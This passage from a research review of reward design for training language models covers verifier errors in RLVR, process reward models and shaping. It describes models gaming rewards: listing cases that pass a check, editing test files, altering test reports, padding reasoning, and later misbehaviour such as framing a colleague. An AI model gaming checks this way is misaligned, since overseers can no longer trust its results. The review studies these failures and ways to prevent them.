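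The diagnosis may have contributed less to the improvement than the table suggests. The revision prompts also listed common mistakes in reward design, while the prompts for single attempts did not. When Wang and colleagues kept this list but removed the specific warnings, success was still 87.6 percent in DoorKey and 70.7 percent in KeyCorridor. When they gave the first attempt the same full instructions, the benefit of revising varied across three language models and two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The coding errors they checked for also disappeared from the rewards they tested when the models were given a complete description of the interface.

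The warnings could also be wrong. Running tasks for simulated robots have no single moment of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. The language model responded by removing terms that had been helping. In a small test on KeyCorridor, turning this warning off raised success from 71 to 100 percent.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, object on theoretical grounds to methods such as Eureka and Text2Reward, which let a language model write a reward of any form. These methods don't require the potential-based form, which guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a bad reward can make a bad policy optimal. They cite Booth and colleagues as evidence that this happens in practice, but that study was of human designers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own generated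 rewards also lack this guarantee.

Hounwanou and colleagues propose that the language model only estimate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to its current subgoal. The program would then use this estimate as a potential, so wrong estimates should only slow learning, as in Müller and Kudenko's method. In a task with three states, the best policy stayed the same even when potentials were up to 20 times as large as the base reward.

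However, the potentials in their formula don't cancel when the agent completes a subgoal, because the program adds the old subgoal's potential on arrival but subtracts the new one's on departure. For example, if the agent has just fetched a key, the potential might be 1 for that subgoal and 0.1 for the next, opening a door. With γ = 0.99, the agent keeps a surplus of 0.99 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.89. Using the new subgoal's potential on arrival as well would make the two cancel. The three-state test could not reveal this problem because it had no changing subgoals.

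Their trial in a grid world also didn't test the proposed reward. Querying the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they switched the shaping off and used the model only to plan. The agent succeeded in 9.3 percent of attempts, compared with 28.1 percent for one trained without a language model, but each had only three short runs, so the difference could be chance. The planner's subgoals used words that the program checking for completion didn't recognize, so the agent never advanced beyond the first subgoal.

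## How do models exploit rewards for the final answer alone?

Many developers of reasoning models avoid the weighting problems in the last section by rewarding little besides the final answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model can't collect reward for partial progress or trade one part of the task against another. But it can still earn reward for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

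### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularized RLVR. It describes the training of a model called R1-Zero, in which each step used 32 questions:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.
2. A verifier compared each final answer with a reference answer or, for programming problems, ran the code on a set of tests.
3. The training program computed each answer's advantage over the average of its group of 16, measured in standard deviations.
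4. An update made answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the size of each change and a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model kept training stable.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

Suppose the verifier accepts 4 of the 16 answers, giving each a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If one of the four accepted answers is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the three correct ones. If the verifier accepts only one answer, that answer's advantage is 3.87. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts therefore has the most influence on hard questions, where the model produces few correct answers.

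### Why DeepSeek chose fixed rules

DeepSeek chose not to train a neural network to score R1-Zero's answers or reasoning steps because it had observed that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining such a network would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

DeepSeek's reward also had a second, equally weighted term for putting the reasoning between designated tags, which a model can earn without solving anything. But once all 16 answers use the tags, this term raises every score by the same amount and no longer affects the advantages.

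For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. It also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now use RLVR. Developers have also extended it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a language model often has to act as the judge. The survey supports DeepSeek's caution about learned scorers. In one experiment, the judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, a fine-tuned judge's scores kept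 rising while true accuracy fell. A rule-based checker only limited how much the model improved.

Rule-based checkers also make mistakes. In mathematics, they mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of correct rewrites of the reference answer. Tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. On 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

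### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a verifier that worked as programmed. They gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explained the directions. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east.

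The verifier checked only whether the rule gave every train in the question the right direction. A model could therefore pass by listing the answers, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", although the prompt asked for the underlying pattern. Some models did this, while others wrote something that looked like a rule but named particular cars, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

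To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after train 0 becomes t1, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty, with these results for a selection of models:

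| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts, 250 hardest | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 0 | 0 | 2% |
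| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 37 percent of all tasks and 74 percent of the hardest ones. Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR do this. No model without RLVR took the shortcut, but neither did two of the OLMo models trained with it. The researchers also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between the two larger OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 for longer and began to take shortcuts.

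Better evidence about the cause comes from an experiment with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one trained with the original verifier and the other with the renamed check. For the copy trained with the original verifier, the rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the reward used in training kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. No gap appeared for the copy trained with the renamed check.

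Both copies received a verdict only on the finished answer, so the better verifier removed the shortcut without any reward for intermediate steps. However, the experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model, and renaming helps only when the shortcut depends on names.

### Test suites with accidental gaps

Programmers usually write tests to catch ordinary mistakes, but a small set of tests can miss many of them. For example, a function that should return the largest number in a list might start its search from 0. It passes any test whose list contains a positive number, but wrongly returns 0 if all the numbers are negative.

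Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing its main questions and criteria before collecting the data. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python problems with two rewards. One used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem.

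After 400 training steps, the models trained on the original tests had received 8.37 percentage points more reward than those trained on larger test suites. On new problems scored with larger test suites, they were only 0.20 points behind, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The weak tests therefore made training look more successful than it was but did little measurable damage to the models' ability.

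The larger test suites also had defects. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that about 48 percent were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits.

The model did not seem to learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. Programs that passed only the original tests made up about 15 percent of rewarded programs both early and late in training. Untrained versions of the models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. In the most persistent case, the 55 wrong programs were all different, whereas a model that had found a reliable trick would probably have repeated it. Zhang also found no growth in two other model families over 800 steps, although the test could have missed a moderate increase in one of them.

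Zhang also found that sampling 16 programs per problem before training could predict fairly accurately which problems would later reward wrong code. A developer could therefore repair the worst tests first. Zhang tested models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems, and does not claim that the results hold for larger models or longer training.

### Searching for a verifier's bugs before training

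Developers can also look for errors without a model's help. Programmers find bugs in ordinary software by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program many awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic, code and tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software).

Ray built verifiers with realistic bugs, such as accepting an answer if the first number in it was correct. These verifiers accepted 83 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of these. The rates are high partly because Ray planted the bugs and chose inputs to trigger them.

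A simple search that kept and varied high-scoring answers found the arithmetic bugs. It reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15 percent of its answers. Ray used fixed answer templates instead of training a language model, so the experiment shows that the bugs are easy to find by trial and error but doesn't measure how often RLVR would find them.

Ray then added checks to the arithmetic verifier one at a time. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 83 to 23 percent. A check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter limit on numerical error brought the share to zero. Although the verifier became more elaborate, each new check could only remove accepted answers, because an answer had to pass every check to earn any reward. Adding a term to a weighted sum does not have the same guarantee.

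A verifier with extra conditions may reject good answers in unfamiliar formats. Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by Ray's standard. In all 10, the correct number appeared in the text but was not properly marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify.

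### Does training amplify errors or inherit them?

Zhang found that a model kept making the same mistakes, while Helff and colleagues found that another took a shortcut increasingly often. Other studies show the same split, partly because they examine different kinds of verifier error.

If a verifier's errors are random, training can tolerate many of them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a verifier's quality by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, so a correct answer earns 0.7 more reward on average than a wrong one. In this theory, errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise found little damage when up to 15 percent of verdicts were wrong. Gupta and Joshi note exceptions, including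 a Llama model whose training collapsed with 30 percent of verdicts reversed, although J was still 0.4.

A model can learn to trigger a verifier's systematic errors, but not its random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic and added flaws to an accurate verifier. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the correct one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100 percent within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so J was close to zero and training stalled.

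In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6 percent with an accurate verifier, 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6 percent when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly still did the arithmetic. With "python", it learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the output. A developer could not have predicted the damage from the verifier's initial error rate, because it depended on what else the model did when it used the word.

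*Countdown-Code* (2026) lets a model cheat more directly. The model has to combine numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that tests its solution. Gupta and Joshi report that cheating took hold in two of eight cases with reinforcement learning alone, and in two of six where earlier training had prepared the model for it. Training can amplify cheating to a peak of 80 to 90 percent of attempts.

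In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation for the conflicting results. They start with an idealized form of RLVR that only filters a model's answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10 percent of the time, and answers that the verifier rejects the other 50 percent. Removing all the rejected answers leaves 80 percent correct and 20 percent wrong. The trained model inherits the error from the original model but makes it twice as often.

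Real training doesn't treat each question separately, because every update changes parameters that the model uses for all of them. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every question, the verifier accepts that answer on a fraction u of the questions, and it accepts a fraction V of all the model's answers. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. The average is:

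u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on half the questions and the model's pass rate is 30 percent, training makes the model give that answer more often. Once the pass rate exceeds 50 percent, training makes the model give it less often. If the verifier accepts the wrong answer on every question, this effect never makes it less frequent, because the pass rate can't exceed 100 percent. In a real model, other effects also matter, and the model may give the wrong answer more often on some questions than on others.

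Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier accepted one wrong answer for each question, and the researchers varied how many questions shared a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13 percent of accepted answers. After training with a low learning rate, they made up 2.5 percent when every question had its own wrong answer and 16 percent when all questions shared one. The 16 percent figure varied widely between runs, but the shared error clearly grew when the learning rate was three times as high. When each question had its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

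They then let the verifier accept two wrong answers per question, one shared by all questions and one unique to each, and compared two repairs: making it reject the shared answer or making it reject the unique ones. Both repairs fixed the same number of errors. At the lower learning rate, rejecting the shared answer led to 98.7 percent accuracy and rejecting the unique ones to 90.9 percent. At the higher rate, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.97 in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

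Li and colleagues suggest that the errors in Zhang's test suites did not spread because each error worked on only one problem, whereas editing the test file in *Countdown-Code* works on every problem. Listing cases in Helff's puzzles would also work on every task, although the names in the list change from task to task. Li and colleagues have not tested this explanation on ordinary language models. Their model had about 100,000 parameters, and they taught it the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began.

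### When reward rises and accuracy falls

A growing share of wrong answers doesn't always reduce accuracy, because the verifier may also be accepting more answers overall. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does. Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then:

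reward = p

accuracy = p(1 − q)

Suppose p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The reward goes up by 0.1, but accuracy falls from 0.48 to 0.42. In general, accuracy falls at any moment when

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift from correct to wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more answers. Moya and colleagues identify two things that affect q. First, when wrong answers make up a larger share of accepted answers, they influence each update more, which tends to increase their share further. Second, whatever helps a model produce accepted answers may help more with wrong ones than with correct ones, or the reverse.

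They also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. If the verifier accepts an answer, the record looks the same whether or not the answer is correct, so more verdicts from the same verifier don't help. Zhang and Helff and colleagues found errors only because they also checked answers with additional tests or renamed trains.

Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 percent were fully correct. When the researchers also checked a quarter of the accepted answers properly and used the results to correct the training updates, accuracy reached 95.2 percent. The test was deliberately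 severe, since the researchers had already taught the model to copy the hint in some of its answers.

### Effects beyond the training task

A flawed reward for passing tests may also affect how a model behaves outside coding. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning later behaved badly in unrelated evaluations. The cheats included altering the test report and ending a program with a success code before the tests could run. The models had learned about these methods from their prompts or synthetic documents.

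In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat, even when their prompts told them not to, but the effects on their other behavior were uneven. One 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 65 percent of trials that tested whether it would frame a colleague, but in under 6 percent of trials on each of three other tests. Golechha and colleagues also found that the synthetic documents made two of the four models behave worse before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Zhang notes that wrong programs that pass weak tests look like honest attempts rather than cheating, so they may not have the same effect.

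### What a single verdict protects against

When only the final answer is rewarded, a model cannot earn more by repeating an intermediate step, imitating careful reasoning, or giving up the main task for an easier term in the reward. To this extent, the studies support Yang and colleagues' argument for sparse rewards. But the model can still exploit errors in how the answer is judged, which is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem that almost any inaccurate proxy is hackable.

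Even a verifier that makes no errors may check the wrong thing. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were true for trivial reasons and others that no one could prove.

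Adding another term to the reward can help. On the Countdown-Code task, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined the flawed test with a second reward, learned from demonstrations, for producing solutions that resemble them. A model trained on the test alone quickly learned to cheat, but one trained on both rewards rarely cheated and solved almost as many problems as a model trained on the true objective, even though 10 percent of the demonstrations contained cheating. The second reward worked because it added information about good solutions that the test lacked. The paper warns that this method will not always prevent hacking.

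## How do models exploit rewards for single reasoning steps?

Grading only the final answer doesn't show which part of a solution went wrong. If a twenty-step solution fails because of an error in the twelfth step, training discourages all twenty. A process reward can single out the error, but it usually comes from a trained model that also makes mistakes, and a policy can exploit those mistakes many times within one response.

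### How a process reward model learns to score steps

Developers train a process reward model on solutions divided into steps, with a label for each step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a label can record either whether the step is correct in itself or how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. Developers can estimate that contribution by having a model finish the solution several times from the same point. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75.

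In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used labels for correctness. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score. They then trained it on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had judged each step of many solutions. They first trained only the new layer, then the whole model.

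The resulting scorer was good at choosing between finished answers. When it picked the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark, 62.6 percent of its picks were correct, compared with 42.4 percent for single answers. But the survey by Liu and colleagues finds that although process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting answers, their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and they may be prone to severe reward hacking. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards whatever the scorer overrates with every update, whereas a model whose answers are only being selected has not adapted to the scorer's mistakes.

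### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

During training, the process reward model scores each step given the problem and the earlier steps. The step's last token receives that score as its reward, and every other token receives 0. Under the standard definition of return, each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues identify this summing of scores as the main cause of gaming with process rewards.

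A step that restates the problem or announces a plan is rarely wrong, so a scorer trained on correctness will tend to rate it highly even if it brings the solution no closer. Suppose a model writes two four-step solutions to the same problem:

| Step | Worked solution | Score | Padded solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States a plan | 0.9 | Restates the problem | 0.9 |
| 2 | Sets up an equation | 0.6 | States a plan | 0.9 |
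| 3 | Solves the equation | 0.5 | Repeats the plan | 0.9 |
| 4 | Gives the answer | 0.6 | Guesses an answer | 0.1 |
| Sum | | 2.6 | | 2.8 |
| Minimum | | 0.5 | | 0.1 |

The padded solution scores higher when the step rewards are summed, and repeating the plan once more would add another 0.9. The robot footballer that vibrated beside the ball collected reward in the same way. If the score is the minimum step reward instead, the worked solution scores higher, and padding cannot raise the minimum.

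Cheng and colleagues therefore value a solution by its weakest step. They took the idea from researchers who use process reward models to choose between finished answers, typically by comparing the answers' lowest scores. Every step up to and including the weakest one gets the lowest score as its return. Later steps get 0, because they don't affect the minimum. In the worked solution, the first three steps would each get 0.5 and the last would get 0.

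In practice, they approximate the minimum by multiplying each score r by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

weight = exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

They set T to 0.1, which makes the weighted scores add up to about 0.55 for the worked solution and 0.10 for the padded one. The rest of the training program can stay the same because it still adds up rewards.

One of the paper's training examples shows the difference. The model was asked to rotate a complex number around a point, and it wrote three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. With the sum, all three planning steps had positive advantages, the largest 2.54, and all six solution steps had negative ones. Even the first solution step, which was correct and scored 0.90, had an advantage of −0.17 because of the errors after it. Training on these advantages would teach the model to plan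 more and solve less. With the weighted scores, all nine steps had negative advantages, and the first wrong step had the largest penalty.

Full training runs gave similar results. Both runs that used the sum collapsed at training step 25, although one of them also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, their average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. The runs that used the minimum were stable for more than 200 steps.

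This is good evidence against the sum, but the minimum also keeps rewards in a much narrower range however long the solution is, which Cheng and colleagues count as one of its advantages. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from smaller rewards and how much from assigning credit to the right steps.

### One enormous step, or none

Cheng and colleagues found that summing the step rewards encouraged a behaviour they call "only thinking, not solving". They also saw two kinds of gaming that the summing did not cause.

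In one case, the model wrote its whole response as a single step with a huge number of tokens. This happened because of how an early version calculated the baseline, the average that the program subtracts to turn rewards into advantages. It took the other responses' average reward per step and subtracted it at every step. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each earn 0.5 in total, the one with ten steps gets 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5, while the one with a single step gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The model learned to avoid step breaks, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length of a response instead of its actual length.

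In the other, the model stopped attempting the problem. It replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that their process reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether anything comes after it. The polite replies contained no mathematical errors, and the reward model scored them highly.

Using the minimum increases the reward for exploiting this loophole. If the padded solution in the table stopped after its third step, its lowest score would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, well above the 0.5 of the worked solution. A model can therefore gain by leaving out risky steps, whereas under the sum it can gain by adding safe ones. In the run that used only step scores and the minimum, the process reward kept rising after about 270 training steps while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same problem appeared in every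 experiment that used step scores alone, and Cheng and colleagues consider it inevitable with this kind of scorer.

### Adding a few known answers

Their remedy was to include some problems with known answers. Of about 8,000 training problems, 800 had a reference answer, and a response that matched it earned an extra reward of 1. "Thank you." can't earn that reward. The average scores on the five benchmarks, in percent, were:

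| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The results in both columns that involve step scores would probably be worse without the minimum, judging by the collapsed runs. With the minimum, models trained on step scores matched the accuracy of those trained on final answers in only about 30 percent as many training steps. The dense reward therefore sped up learning, as designers want it to.

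The table makes the runs with step scores alone look better than they were, because Cheng and colleagues report the best saved copy of each model and so leave out any later decline. A developer without reference answers would have trouble knowing when to stop training. The largest gain in the last column is the combined reward's five-point lead over final answers alone for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This gain is less reliable than it looks, because most of it comes from a single competition with 40 problems, of which the model solved 33 instead of 24. The gains for the other two models are smaller but spread over more of the benchmarks.

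### The collapse at step 365

Combining step scores with known answers could also fail. In another run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards. Training went well until step 360, and up to then the model's wrong answers were often long and repetitive, but its correct answers were not. At step 361, some responses that the verifier accepted also became highly repetitive or reached the length limit. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply.

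Cheng and colleagues blame these accepted responses for the collapse. The verifier checked only the final answer, so a response that reached the right number but repeated itself for thousands of tokens earned full reward, and training reinforced the repetition along with the answer. The process reward model could have penalised the repetition, but its training data contained no such text. When Cheng and colleagues used an automatic measure of repetition to withhold the reward from these responses, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the measure did not detect.

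The failure therefore required both rewards to have the same blind spot. Doubling the step scores may have made the failure more likely, but the signal that Cheng and colleagues consider fatal came from the final-answer reward.

### When no step reward helps

A process reward can also fail when the model isn't gaming it. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on multi-step deduction puzzles. In one dataset, the model had to work out the price of a dish from statements such as "2 tuna poke bowls cost 18 dollars more than a spaghetti carbonara". In the other, it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of rules. About half of the puzzles lacked the information needed to reach the conclusion, and the correct response to those was to say so.

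Rewarding only the final answer failed on the price puzzles because all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was correct for exactly half of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues then tried many kinds of process rewards. They divided the reasoning at sentence endings, line breaks or explicit step markers. The scores came from a language model judge, a rule that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, and measures of the model's uncertainty. Some versions rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and others combined the two.

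None of these designs gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either dataset. The failure of the rule that checked intermediate values is the most informative, because that rule measured real progress instead of a judge's impression. Liu and colleagues found it very hard to design a suitable reward for each step, and any plausible design suited only one kind of puzzle. They don't give separate figures for the designs, and they report a lack of learning, not gaming.

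It helped to add a known correct solution to the five responses that the model wrote for each puzzle. Even if all five are wrong, the added solution has an advantage of 2.24 and each wrong one −0.45, so the model can still learn from the puzzle. With this change, Qwen3-1.7B answered 99.3 percent of the price puzzles correctly, but the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, reached only 65.7 percent.

### Step rewards built from potentials

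Potential-based shaping seems well suited to the padding problem. If the reward for each step is the change in a potential, a step that brings the solution no closer earns nothing. By the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, the best policy also stays the same, as long as the final state has a potential of zero.

In group-based training such as GRPO, all the responses in a group start from the same prompt. Without discounting, the potential-based shaping rewards for each response therefore add up to the negative of the prompt's potential, which is the same for the whole group. When the program subtracts the group's average, that number cancels out and the shaping has no effect. Shaping can still help if the program credits each step separately. But a bonus that changes how whole responses compare with one another can't be purely potential-based, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

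#### Rewarding a tool call for what it changes

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. To measure whether a crop helped, the model must give a short answer just before the code runs and another after seeing the result. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first, so a crop that leads the model from a wrong answer to a right one earns 2, and one that does the reverse earns −2.

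Feng and colleagues also tested a reward that added the two scores instead of subtracting the first from the second. A model can exploit the sum by writing its guess into its reasoning early, so that both short answers copy it. A correct early guess then earns 2 without any help from the tool, but it earns 0 when the first score is subtracted. The model trained on the sum improved fastest at first but finished below one trained with ordinary GRPO. It averaged 67.5 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0 percent for the full method, which uses the difference.

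The difference has the form of a potential-based reward with γ = 1, where the potential is the score of the short answer. But it covers only the middle of the response. Full shaping would also reward the model for a correct first answer and subtract the potential at the end. Without those terms, a response gets 2 if it is wrong before the crop and right afterward, but 0 if it is right both times. In principle, a model could get more reward by giving a worse first answer. Feng and colleagues limit this reward's influence by weighting it at 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer.

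Normalising the differences across a group moves the reward further from the theorem's conditions, because the same improvement is then rewarded differently depending on the other responses. If one response in eight earns 2 and the rest earn 0, that response has an advantage of 2.65. If four of the eight earn 2, each of those has an advantage of only 1. The program also omits this reward for crops that made the answer worse, so only the final-answer reward penalises them. Potential-based shaping needs negative values for those crops so that its terms cancel.

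The subtraction itself still protects against early guesses, and there is still reason to expect the reward to point in roughly the right direction. Feng and colleagues accept this limit, describing their use of the theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

#### Giving up the guarantee to shorten reasoning

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, credit each part of a response separately. They divide the reasoning into segments at points where the model is uncertain about its next token. At each division, they make the model answer at once several times, and the share of correct answers becomes the potential Φ. The advantage of a segment is:

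final-answer reward + 0.3 × (γ × Φ after the segment − Φ before it)

Here γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer, so a longer segment has to make more progress to earn the same reward. Ai and colleagues break the theorem's conditions on purpose by varying γ. They want the model to reason more briefly, and a reward that left the best policy unchanged would not teach it to do so.

In place of the guarantee, they prove that every correct response earns more than every incorrect one if the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. With their weight of 0.3, a correct response earns at least 0.7 and an incorrect one at most 0.3, so a short incorrect response can't earn more than a long correct one.

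This protects the ranking of responses but not of policies, which depends on average reward. Suppose the potential averages 0.5. The length penalty on a long segment is then about 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015. Ignoring the small difference in potential gained, a policy that is right 62 percent of the time and writes long segments averages about 0.605 per segment. A policy that is right 61 percent of the time and avoids the penalty averages 0.61, so the less accurate policy earns more reward on average.

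Ai and colleagues also found that the penalty could be too strong. When they let γ fall to 0.7, the model cut its reasoning short and its performance collapsed. At that value, a segment that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 earns 0.7 − 0.875 = −0.175 before weighting, so the model loses reward for making progress. The segment would earn a positive reward only if γ were above 0.875, although a lower limit of 0.8 hurt performance only slightly. With the limit at 0.9, the method was about 3 points more accurate than GRPO across three models and used roughly 30 percent fewer tokens.

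They also describe a loophole in an earlier method, MRT, which gives each segment of a successful response a bonus of 1 − Φ, where Φ is the potential at the segment's start. Suppose two responses reach the correct answer, one directly through potentials of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the other after a wrong turn, through 0.25, 0 and 0.5. The direct response receives a total bonus of 1.5, while the one with the wrong turn receives 2.25. If each segment were rewarded for its change in potential instead, both responses would receive 0.75.

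Ai and colleagues call the detour "sandbagging". They found that falls in potential sometimes became more frequent late in MRT training but declined steadily with their own method. That fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since a model can also get confused for other reasons. The incentive also depends on how the program uses the bonuses. If each bonus affects only the segment that earned it, the bonus for recovering doesn't reward the earlier segment that caused the confusion.

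#### A bonus for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, score the reasoning as a whole. They collected pairs of solutions with correct final answers and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge which was better reasoned. The criteria covered the organisation of the argument and the quality of its individual steps, including how efficient each was. They then trained a "thinking reward model" on these judgements and combined its score q, converted to a number between 0 and 1, with the verifier's verdict v, which is 0 or 1:

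reward = v × (0.8 + 0.2q)

A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its reasoning looks, and a correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues' proof that this reward has the same best policies as the verifier alone has two problems. They treat the thinking score as a potential and add up its changes over the response, but they set the potential to zero only at the prompt, not at the end, so the whole final thinking score remains in the sum. Grześ showed that this leftover term can change the best policy, and here it makes up the entire bonus. Their potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the state in the middle of a solution doesn't yet determine.

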